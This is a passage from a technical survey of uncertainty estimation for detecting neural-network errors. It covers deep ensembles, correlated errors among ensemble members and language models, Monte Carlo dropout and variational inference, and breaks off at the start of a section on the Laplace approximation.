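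Disagreement between members trained from different seeds reflects the variability of a single member's prediction better than that of the ensemble's average. Averaging $M$ networks divides the variance due to seeds by $M$, but the members' disagreement does not shrink by the same factor. In a large ensemble, most of the remaining variation in the averaged prediction comes from the choice of training data, which disagreement does not measure. Disagreement can still help find errors, because inputs that are hard for one member are often hard for the ensemble too.

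### Ensembles compared with larger networks

A larger single network can also make fewer errors, so a fair test of disagreement compares an ensemble with a single network of similar accuracy. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, ran several such tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used a measure of uncertainty, $U(p) = 1-\sum_k p_k^2$, that splits exactly into two parts:

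$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U\big(p^{(m)}\big) + \text{variance among members}$$

Two networks that predict 0.99/0.01 and 0.01/0.99 have an average uncertainty of 0.02 and a variance of 0.48, for a total of 0.50. The variance equals the amount by which averaging the predictions improves the Brier score. Whichever class is correct, the networks' Brier scores average 0.98, and the ensemble's score is 0.50.

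Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagree more on shifted images because each network is less certain by itself, so their disagreement is not a separate warning of unfamiliar inputs. They trained five networks for each of ten designs on CIFAR-10 and each of three on ImageNet. As in earlier studies, the variance of the members' predictions was higher on shifted images. But among inputs with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same on ordinary and shifted images, with differences that were at most a few percent or not statistically significant.

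An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had the same Brier scores as one wider network, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about as high as between two ensembles or two single networks of equal performance. Across a much larger collection of models, ensembles did no better on shifted data than their results on ordinary data predicted.

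These experiments are strong evidence that better probabilities are not unique to ensembles, but weaker evidence about failure detection, because Abe and colleagues did not measure failure AUROC. Ensemble members could disagree equally on ordinary and shifted images and still disagree more on errors than on correct predictions. Two systems with equal Brier scores can also rank their errors differently, although the similar gains on individual images make a large difference less likely.

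Later theory supports the comparison with larger networks. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies simplified regression models that train only a last layer on top of random features. When each member has more features than training examples, an infinite ensemble gives the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among members measures how far a member's prediction is expected to be from the infinitely wide model's. This variance matches a standard Bayesian uncertainty if the features are Gaussian, but the two differed substantially in experiments with features more like those of real networks. Real networks also learn their earlier layers, so the proof does not cover them directly.

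Xia and Bouganis found a clearer advantage for ensembles when they compared systems by computation instead of accuracy. On ImageNet, pairs of networks were slightly worse at selective prediction than enlarged single networks when computation was limited, but could be better when it was plentiful. Pairs also detected OOD images more reliably, while enlarging a network sometimes gave no improvement. For that test, they averaged the members' uncertainty scores and did not use disagreement between them. The result supports using ensembles in practice and does not contradict Abe and colleagues, who also note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

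### Cheaper ensembles

Some variants save memory or computation by sharing weights among the members, which can remove much of the variety. BatchEnsemble keeps one weight matrix per layer and gives each member two short vectors that rescale its rows and columns. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need about 1.01 million weights instead of 4 million. Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members were almost identical on CIFAR-10, with a disagreement of 0.002 compared with 0.037 for a deep ensemble. Its accuracy was 93.8 percent, compared with 95.2 for the deep ensemble and 94.1 for a single network. BatchEnsemble had done better in its original paper, with larger networks and longer training. Another option is to train several small output networks, called heads, on the features from one shared backbone. Jain and Bates did this for skin lesions, with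 ten heads on a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50. The heads can classify the same features differently, but they cannot distinguish a malignant lesion from a benign one if the backbone gives both the same features.

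## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

An ensemble used as a failure detector resembles a safety system with redundant channels, where several parts do the same job and any disagreement raises an alarm. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) describes such a system with two neural networks, which returns a positive result only if both networks agree and otherwise returns "undecided". If the second network is an exact copy of the first, the comparison can catch only random hardware faults, because the copy repeats all of the first network's mistakes. To catch one of those mistakes, the second network must differ from the first in a way that changes its prediction on that input.

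Reliability engineers call it a common-mode failure when several channels fail from a single cause. An ensemble fails this way when all its members assign a high probability to the same wrong class. Their disagreement is then close to zero, as in the earlier shared-error example, so the system accepts the error.

The same problem affects N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the chance of a majority failure falls exponentially with the number of versions if the versions fail independently. But programmers with similar training tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. Among 24 versions that each failed at least once, simultaneous failures were significantly more common than independence would predict.

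### The beta factor

Engineers often describe common-mode failures with a beta factor, $\beta$, the share of each channel's failures that affect all channels at once. If each of $M$ networks makes a confident error on a share $q$ of inputs, then all of them err together on a share of about

$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^M$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five networks is confidently wrong on 1 percent of inputs. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on 1 input in 10 billion. If all five share a tenth of their errors, they are all wrong on about 1 input in 1,000. That rate would be about the same for fifty networks with the same shared errors, because adding networks reduces only the chance that independent errors coincide, which is already negligible. Disagreement within an ensemble of any size can therefore flag at most 90 percent of one network's confident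 errors.

Real errors do not divide so neatly into shared and independent ones, since some inputs mislead four networks out of five. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, instead gives each question its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution (which is unrelated to the beta factor). For members with average accuracy $a$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors of any two, the probability that all $M$ err is

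$$\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

When several wrong answers are possible, Liu multiplies this by $s^M$, where $s$ is the probability that a model gives the most common wrong answer when it errs.

In the beta-factor illustration, the correlation between two networks' errors is about 0.1. With the same correlation and accuracy, Liu's formula gives a probability of about 1 in 60,000 that all five networks are wrong together. The beta-factor model gives 1 in 1,000, and independent errors would give 1 in 10 billion. The correlation between pairs of networks is therefore not enough to estimate how often a whole ensemble fails.

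### Common causes

Members that differ only in their random seeds share nearly everything else, and each shared ingredient can cause shared errors:

- Wrong training labels: if annotators consistently label one kind of lesion as benign, every network that fits the labels learns the same mistake.
- Gaps in the training data: all members must extrapolate from the same examples, and similar networks may extrapolate in similar ways.
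- Spurious features: if doctors photographed most malignant lesions next to a ruler, any network can reduce its training loss by detecting rulers.
- Architecture: a design that shrinks images to a low resolution loses small details, whatever the weights.
- Pretrained weights: members that start from one pretrained network inherit the same features, much like heads on a shared backbone.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) tested whether spurious features in the training data lead different networks to the same errors. If they do, changing the data should reduce the overlap in errors more than changing the architecture. Two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, shared fewer errors than two different architectures trained on ImageNet. Also as predicted, a very restricted network shared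 fewer errors with ResNet-50 than a flexible one did, but the difference was small on one of the five test sets.

### Overlap from seeds, architectures and data

Networks trained with different seeds can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash. A band of two standard deviations around their average should contain the true displacement about 95 percent of the time. It contained the true displacement 42 percent of the time on average across five test simulations, and 5 percent of the time in the worst one, where the band was 2.4 mm wide.

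Most of the useful disagreement came from one badly trained network, which had an error of 6.7 percent compared with about 2.5 percent for each of the others. It widened the band to 10 or 11 mm in three simulations, which raised coverage of the true value to about two thirds. The test was small and had only two design variables, so it may have left less room for variation than image classification does. But the mechanism is general because, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. An ensemble therefore flags an unfamiliar input only if its members happen to respond to it differently.

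In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) measured how much errors overlap across 82 image models. They paired a ResNet-50 with models of similar accuracy and counted the ImageNet images that only one model in each pair classified correctly. This number was lowest when only the random initialization differed. It rose with changes to training settings, then architecture, then training objective, and was highest for models trained on different large data sets.

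The ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.5 percent, and a model trained on captioned web images had 75.5 percent. Together they reached 83.4 percent, about 7 points more than the ResNet-50 alone. In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, adding a second network that differed only in its seed and data order raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Different training data also led to different strengths, with one model trained on captioned images doing better on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 doing better on nature. Each tended to be more confident on images that it alone classified correctly.

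Text classifiers can follow a similar pattern. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system with nine voters for detecting harmful posts in German. Voters trained by the same method on different subsets of the data agreed closely, and most of the disagreement was between voters with different training methods or base models.

### Shared errors in language models

Language models from different companies make many of the same errors, even though they differ in design and training data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answered wrongly. Pairs drawn from 71 models on one leaderboard did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if errors were random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13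 percent. Models with the same developer or base architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and other shared characteristics.

Faulty questions explain some of the most extreme agreement between models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such flaws were rare in the test as a whole, but they are a reason to check the label before counting a unanimous error as a common-mode failure.

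When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 had an accuracy of 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905.

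The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. The models' average accuracy was about 0.75, and voting among models with these accuracies and independent errors would have reached at least 0.98. The actual vote achieved about two fifths of that gain, a ratio that *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls redundancy effectiveness. Manrique and colleagues stress that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but this is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would achieve 98.7 percent.

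Disagreement could still have flagged most of the vote's errors. The vote was wrong on about 48 questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only five. A system that accepted only unanimous answers would have flagged at least 43 of the vote's errors. But it would have accepted answers to at most 100 of the 305 questions, the 95 that every model got right and the five that every model got wrong. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a ruling issued after the models' training, and adding similar models would not fix either problem.

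Liu obtained better coverage with four strong models from different developers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they agreed unanimously on 85 percent of questions, and 99.5 percent of those answers were right. Liu emphasizes the share of all questions with a unanimous wrong answer, which is low in mathematics. For a failure detector, the share of errors matters more, and it follows from Liu's figures:

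| Test | Majority answer wrong | Unanimous wrong answer | Share of errors that are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| MATH-500 | 4.4% | 0.4% | 9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 26.6% | 4.0% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 63.1% | 3.0% | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 54.2% | 14.3% | 26% |

On GSM8K, the models were rarely wrong, but about half of their errors were unanimous, so no threshold on agreement could catch them. On GPQA, the majority answer was usually wrong, but almost all of these errors could be detected from disagreement among the models. The unanimous errors on GPQA came from shared conventions, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's default unit.

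Using models from different developers reduced the overlap in errors only modestly. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. Each model can also be highly confident in the errors that remain. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model were both wrong on 15 of 46 GPQA questions, and that on 10 of those 15 both chose the same wrong option with high confidence. That is 67 percent agreement, compared with 31 percent expected by chance, but the sample is small.

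A shared error matters less if the user needs only the difference between two predictions. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate human responses in different countries. The models shared 58 percent of their error variance, and 65 percent of the shared part was the same in every country. Comparing two countries cancels this part. Disagreement among the models identified invalid comparisons with an AUROC of 0.87, about 0.16 higher than its AUROC for absolute levels.

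### Why forcing disagreement backfires

One remedy is to train the members to disagree. In regression, an ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions, as with the Brier score earlier. More disagreement therefore lowers the ensemble's error if the members' average error stays the same, but it usually doesn't.

Suppose the true value is 10. Two members that both predict 10 give an ensemble error of zero, and so do two members that predict 7 and 13. In the second case, the members' average squared error and their variance are both 9, and the ensemble's squared error is the difference between them. Training that minimizes only the ensemble's error therefore treats the two cases as equally good. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found that such training produces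 opposite offsets in the members' predictions, which cancel on the training data but not reliably on new inputs. On ImageNet, five jointly trained ResNet-18 networks reached 62.7 percent accuracy, compared with 68.1 percent for five trained separately. Joint training was also worse in all seven other comparisons. The offsets would also make disagreement a less reliable sign of failure, because members can disagree widely on an input that each could predict well.

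A milder approach is to keep the members' separate losses and add a reward for disagreement. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles with four such methods, which could also penalize disagreement. Rewarding it improved 73 percent of ensembles of small networks, but it harmed 61 percent of ensembles of large ones and did not significantly change another 29 percent. Penalizing disagreement left 74 percent of large-network ensembles as good as before or better.

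Rewarding disagreement backfires because most predictions of a large network are correct and confident. If every member gives the right class a probability of 0.99, they can disagree substantially only if at least one lowers that probability. Adding disagreement only to errors would require knowing where the errors are, which is what a failure detector is supposed to find out. Abe and colleagues confirmed that an ordinary ensemble had correctly classified most of the images on which disagreement greatly increased. They did not measure failure AUROC, but extra disagreement on correct predictions would tend to cause false alarms.

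### Better members and different data

Improving the members works better than making them disagree. In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues combined existing networks into more than 1,000 ensembles. Among ensembles with equally good members, those that mixed architectures did slightly better. But the best ensembles overall consisted of the strongest networks, which disagreed little.

Choosing members that fail on different inputs seems to be another way to reduce shared errors. In *Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity*, Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023) measured how often the other networks failed on the inputs that each network got wrong, then removed groups of networks that tended to fail together. Four of ten CIFAR-10 networks chosen this way reached 97.15 percent accuracy, compared with 96.33 percent for all ten. Five of ten ImageNet networks reached 80.77 percent,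 compared with 79.82 percent for all ten.

However, those four and five networks were also the most accurate in their pools, so ranking by accuracy alone would have selected the same ensembles. One of the ten ImageNet networks had an accuracy of only 56.6 percent. Stronger members could therefore explain the results as well as independent failures could.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that training the members on different data is the most promising way to reduce the overlap in their errors without weakening them. It is also harder to arrange, since a hospital with one collection of labelled scans cannot easily obtain a second with different flaws.

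### Disagreement in very large networks

Disagreement can shrink as networks grow, even if shared errors remain. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this shrinkage epistemic uncertainty collapse and begins with an easily proved case in which each ensemble member is itself the average of many networks. As the number of networks in each average grows, the averages all approach the same prediction, so the disagreement between them approaches zero. But averaging does not remove an error that all the networks share.

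Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups and treating each group's average as one member. With larger groups, mutual information fell on photographs of house numbers and was slightly worse at distinguishing those photographs from CIFAR-10 images. Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average over its own units in a similar way. In ensembles of simple networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information did fall as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same.

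Smaller uncertainty scores do not make a worse detector if the ranking stays the same. In the handwritten-digit experiment, wider networks were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images despite their lower mutual information. Kirsch also acknowledges that internal averaging is only one possible explanation. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models share more errors, which is a more direct warning because it concerns mistakes and not just the size of the scores.

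Some of the lost disagreement may be recoverable from inside a network. Many image classifiers average their features over all regions of an image before predicting a class. Kirsch removed this step from trained ImageNet networks to get a separate prediction for each region, and used the disagreement between regions to reject uncertain inputs. For ResNet models, the accepted predictions were more accurate than when the original network's entropy was used to reject inputs. After Kirsch rescaled the models' confidence to improve calibration, the advantage remained only among the least uncertain inputs. The regional predictions also come from the same weights, so they can all repeat an error that the network learned from its training data.

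## Monte Carlo dropout and variational weight distributions

Monte Carlo dropout obtains many predictions from one trained network by switching off a random subset of its units for each prediction. It needs only one training run, while a deep ensemble needs one for each member. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 218 medical imaging papers in which Monte Carlo dropout was the most common uncertainty method.

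Dropout began as a training technique against overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training examples. Each training step sets the output of every unit in certain layers to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate. Most software also divides the outputs of the remaining units by $1-p$, which keeps the expected total the same. The network then cannot depend too heavily on any one unit. Normally dropout is off once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

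1. Train the network with dropout.
2. Run it $T$ times on a new input, with a new random set of units switched off on each pass.
3. Average the $T$ predictions and compute an uncertainty score from them, as for an ensemble.

Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on a network trained to read handwritten digits, using an image of a 1 rotated by increasing angles. At some angles the network labelled the image a 5, but the probability of a 5 varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1 between passes. A detector based on this spread could have flagged the error.

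All the forward passes use the same trained weights. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) warns that dropout samples tend to be correlated, which makes them less varied.

### The number of passes

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues tried 10 to 100 passes on brain scans, and the average uncertainty levelled off at about 20 to 30 passes.

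Individual patients' scores can be unstable even when the average is stable. The variance measured from $T$ passes is on average $1-1/T$ times the variance from unlimited passes, or 90 percent with ten passes and 97 percent with thirty. If the outputs for a single input are Gaussian, however, the measured standard deviation has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$, or 24 percent with ten passes, 13 percent with thirty and 7 percent with a hundred. Two patients with similar scores can therefore swap ranks when the network runs again. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the ranking is stable.

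Extra passes are cheap if only the last layers use dropout, because the earlier layers then need to run only once per input.

### Variational inference

The Bayesian argument for Monte Carlo dropout relies on variational inference. Computing the exact posterior over millions of weights is too expensive, so variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$:

1. Choose a family of simple distributions over the weights, with adjustable parameters.
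2. Draw weights from the current $q$ and measure their loss on the training data.
3. Add a penalty for how far $q$ is from the prior.
4. Adjust the parameters of $q$ to reduce the total, and repeat.

The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the prior and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. $\mathcal{L}(q)$ differs from the divergence between $q$ and the posterior only by a constant, so minimising it finds the member of the family closest to the posterior by this measure. As Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, point out, this divergence ignores regions where $q$ is small. The fitted distribution can therefore leave out parts of the posterior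 and understate epistemic uncertainty.

A common choice is the mean-field Gaussian family, which gives each weight its own mean and variance and treats all weights as independent. This doubles the number of parameters, so a network with 1 million weights needs 2 million. Representing the correlations between all pairs of weights would take about 500 billion more.

Dropout corresponds to a different family, in which a unit's outgoing weights on each pass are either all at their trained values or all zero. Fitting this distribution means choosing the trained values, while the dropout rate stays fixed. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximately minimises $\mathcal{L}(q)$ for this family, so networks already trained with dropout need no change.

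*Variational Bayesian dropout: pitfalls and fixes* explains that the objective in this derivation is ill-defined. Dropout puts all its probability on isolated weight values, each of which has zero probability under a continuous posterior, so the divergence between the two distributions is infinite. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, replaces each isolated value with a very narrow Gaussian, but the divergence grows without limit as the Gaussian narrows. The dropout passes may still be useful, but the theory does not guarantee that their spread is a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

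### A spread that need not shrink with more data

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the amount of training data grows. Ian Osband argued in 2016 that the spread of dropout predictions need not fall, because it depends on a dropout rate chosen by hand.

A unit with a weight of 1, an input of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5 returns 2 on half the passes and 0 on the other half, because software doubles the output when the unit stays on. The mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the weight is the same, the standard deviation is 1 whether the network was trained on ten examples or ten million. By comparison, a Bayesian estimate of an average from examples with a noise standard deviation of 1 would have a standard deviation of about 0.32 after ten examples and 0.0003 after ten million.

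Training could reduce the spread by changing the weight, but the final weight does not depend on the number of examples. If the targets average 2 and training minimises squared error, the expected loss for a weight $w$ is $(w-2)^2 + w^2$ plus a constant. The first term is the squared error of the average output, and the second is the variance due to dropout. The minimum is at $w=1$ for any number of examples.

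In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove that duplicating every example in a data set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, for any network design and loss. They call the case somewhat contrived, but it shows that the distribution from dropout with a fixed rate does not narrow just because there are more examples.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, correct and extend Osband's analysis. They trained a linear network with 500 units on 3,200 examples whose targets averaged 10, and measured the variance of its output across passes:

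| Dropout rate | Variance predicted by theory | Measured, noise of 1 in the data | Measured, noise of 10 in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

Increasing the noise tenfold raised the measured variance by only 16 to 31 percent, while the variance of a Bayesian estimate of the average would rise about a hundredfold. Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled the measured variance.

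The standard deviation in the linear network is also proportional to the predicted value, so larger predictions look more uncertain. Verdoja and Kyrki also trained a nonlinear network to predict a constant. When its last layer had a bias term, which is added to the output and is not affected by dropout, the network stored the constant in that term and the spread fell to zero.

### Learned rates and rankings

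Tuning the dropout rate can make the spread depend on the amount of data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that a fixed rate is a defect and propose learning each layer's rate during training. The penalty in $\mathcal{L}(q)$ pushes the rates towards 0.5, while the training data push them towards zero, more strongly as the dataset grows. Training needs a smooth function of the rate, so Gal and colleagues replace each on/off switch with a number between 0 and 1, usually close to one of the two.

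They tested this on simulated points scattered around a straight line. As the data set grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread of the predictions shrank. In the one-unit example, the same change in rate would reduce the standard deviation from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.82. A Bayesian standard deviation typically falls by a factor of about 32 when the data increase a thousandfold, so most of a fall that large would have to come from the weights. Osband and colleagues note that learning the rates doesn't guarantee how quickly the approximation improves.

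*Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate approaches zero as data accumulate, but reports mixed results for deeper networks. Those results depended on the assumed noise level in the data. At one assumed level, the variational objective favoured a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, although networks without dropout gave better probabilities on test data. Learning the rate can therefore make the result depend on a noise level that someone has to choose.

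Failure detection arguably needs only a good ranking, whatever the scale of the scores. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that mutual information from dropout fell within a narrow range, but suggested that these scores might be good enough when only their relative values matter.

However, the fixed spread can also distort the ranking. Suppose one unit responds only to a common type of lesion, with ten million training examples, and another only to a rare type, with ten. If the targets for both types average 2, both weights settle at 1 and both types get a standard deviation of 1. A Bayesian estimate would be far more uncertain about the rare type. A penalty on large weights makes the dropout ranking worse, because it shrinks the rare type's weight, and therefore its spread, more. In real networks many units respond to each input, and the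 spread may still be larger on unfamiliar inputs, but this has to be checked by experiment.

### Overconfidence between clusters of data

Suppose a hospital trains a network on patients aged 20 to 30 and 70 to 80. The network's epistemic uncertainty should be higher for 50-year-olds, but a mean-field network can be as confident about them as about the patients in its training data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li et al., 2019) attributes this to the mean-field assumption that weights are independent. For a network to fit the data on both sides of the gap and still be uncertain within it, the weights must vary together, so that a change in one offsets a change in another.

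Suppose a model has two weights, and the training data determine their sum $w_1+w_2$ to within a standard deviation of 0.1 but leave their difference $w_1-w_2$ with a standard deviation of 1. In the posterior, one weight tends to fall when the other rises. A mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so it must give each a narrow distribution to keep the sum accurate. The best mean-field Gaussian gives the difference a standard deviation of only 0.14, so for a new input whose output is $w_1-w_2$, it understates the standard deviation by a factor of about seven.

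Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that dropout has the same problem in networks with one hidden layer. They consider ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the variance of the output at input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,h_i(x)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

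where $h_i(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ is its outgoing weight and $b$ is the bias. Each squared term is flat and then curves upwards, so the sum cannot have a peak between two low points. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is at most 0.01 anywhere on the line between them. For mean-field Gaussians the limit is the sum of the two variances, 0.02, and applies only to certain lines. A better prior or training algorithm cannot remove either limit.

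Networks with two hidden layers can represent high uncertainty in the gap, but training does not always find a solution that does. Foong and colleagues saw similar failures in deeper networks on small data sets. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) makes a more favorable case for mean-field networks and shows uncertainty in the gap increasing with depth. That experiment also covered a range of settings for the balance between prior and data, which may have helped.

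The problem can be severe on real data. Foong, Li and colleagues sorted regression data by one input variable, trained networks on the first and last thirds, and tested them on the gap between. On data about energy use and naval propulsion, mean-field networks did about as badly as ordinary ones, which scored dozens or hundreds of nats below the linearised Laplace approximation. A nat is a unit of log-likelihood, and a model that scores 24 nats lower on a true value gives it less than a ten-billionth of the probability density that the other model does. On three other data sets, even the ordinary networks were competitive. Such gaps are most likely when inputs have few variables, so these results are less informative about image classifiers.

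### Tests on regression data and brain scans

Gal and Ghahramani compared dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression data sets, and dropout had the best test log-likelihood on all ten. On Boston house prices, the log-likelihood was −2.46 with dropout and −2.59 with the dropout rate set to zero. Log-likelihood, like log loss, can improve without any gain in error detection.

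Mosquera Rojas and colleagues measured error detection directly. They trained a network on scans of 1,466 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and tested it on 236 patients from two other collections. The network outlines the tumour and predicts its grade and two genetic features that guide treatment: a mutation in the IDH gene and the loss of parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 (1p/19q co-deletion). They counted an outline as an error if its Dice score, a measure of overlap with the correct outline, was 0.70 or less.

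They compared 30 dropout passes through one network, an ensemble of five networks with dropout off, and a combination with 30 passes through each of the five. All three used total uncertainty as the score. Each cell gives the results for dropout, the ensemble and the combination, in that order:

| Task | Error rate | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 18% / 17% / 17% | 0.73 / 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.10 / 0.10 / 0.09 |
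| 1p/19q co-deletion | 10% / 10% / 9% | 0.84 / 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.03 |
| Tumour grade | 29% / 30% / 28% | 0.78 / 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.12 |
| Tumour outline | 17% / 13% / 12% | 0.95 / 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.13 / 0.12 / 0.12 |

No method ranked errors best on every task, and the differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. For IDH mutations, the 95 percent confidence interval for dropout's failure AUROC runs from 0.62 to 0.82. The clearest advantage of using several networks is a lower error rate for outlines. Applying the earlier formula for AUGRC to these rounded figures gives about 0.022 for dropout, 0.015 for the ensemble and 0.011 for the combination. Averaged over all thresholds, the combination would therefore accept about half as many bad outlines as dropout alone, mainly because it produces fewer of them.

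The high failure AUROC for 1p/19q co-deletion is less impressive than it looks. Only 25 of the 230 tumours with a known label had the deletion, and the accuracy figures for dropout imply that the network recognised about three of them. Since the network almost always predicted "no deletion", nearly all its errors were missed deletions. Detecting its errors was therefore almost the same task as detecting deletions, which the network did with an AUROC of 0.85.

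Mutual information from dropout was no better than total uncertainty on any task. Its failure AUROC was 0.68 for 1p/19q co-deletion, compared with 0.84 for total uncertainty, and 0.70 for tumour grade, compared with 0.78.

Mosquera Rojas and colleagues chose a dropout rate of 0.25 after trying rates from 0.2 to 0.6 on the test patients, which may slightly favour dropout in the comparison. Higher rates generally worsened both the accuracy and the predicted probabilities. The comparison did not include the softmax confidence of a single network, so it cannot show whether dropout's extra forward passes were worthwhile.

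Balabanov and colleagues found a different advantage in combining dropout with ensembles. On CIFAR images, the combination matched a reference posterior from a long simulation more closely than a plain ensemble did. This does not by itself mean that it detects errors better.

### Networks trained without dropout

Adding dropout only at test time can degrade the predictions of a network trained without it. Suppose two units contribute +20 and −15 to the difference between two logits. The total is +5, a confident prediction. With a dropout rate of 0.5 and the usual doubling of the units that remain, the difference becomes +10, +40, −30 or 0, each on a quarter of the passes. The prediction therefore reverses on a quarter of the passes, even if the training set contains thousands of similar inputs. Training with dropout discourages such large opposing contributions because they increase the loss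 when one of the units is dropped.

If a network was trained without dropout, the spread across dropout passes partly measures how much the network depends on particular units. The variational argument does not apply because training never fitted the weights to the dropout family. *Rate-In* (2024) proposes adapting the dropout rates at test time, because using one fixed rate throughout a network can add unnecessary noise in some layers. An operator can keep the original network's prediction and use the dropout passes only for the uncertainty score. This preserves accuracy, but the score may still rank errors poorly.

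## The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation estimates epistemic uncertainty for a trained network without changing its weights. It treats the weights as the peak of the posterior and centers on them a Gaussian whose width depends on how sharply the training loss curves there. Pierre-Simon Laplace published the technique in 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in the early 1990s. The method never became as popular as ensembles or variational methods. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) suggests this is because researchers wrongly assumed that it required a lot of computation, was hard to implement and was less accurate. The paper was released with a software library for the method.

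### From curvature to uncertainty

Training with log loss and a penalty on large weights minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p(D\mid\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and $\lambda$ is the prior precision, which is one divided by the prior's variance. Apart from a constant, $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative logarithm of the posterior, so weights $\theta^*$ at a minimum of the loss are at a peak of the posterior. The slope of the loss is zero there, which leaves the curvature as the first term that matters nearby:

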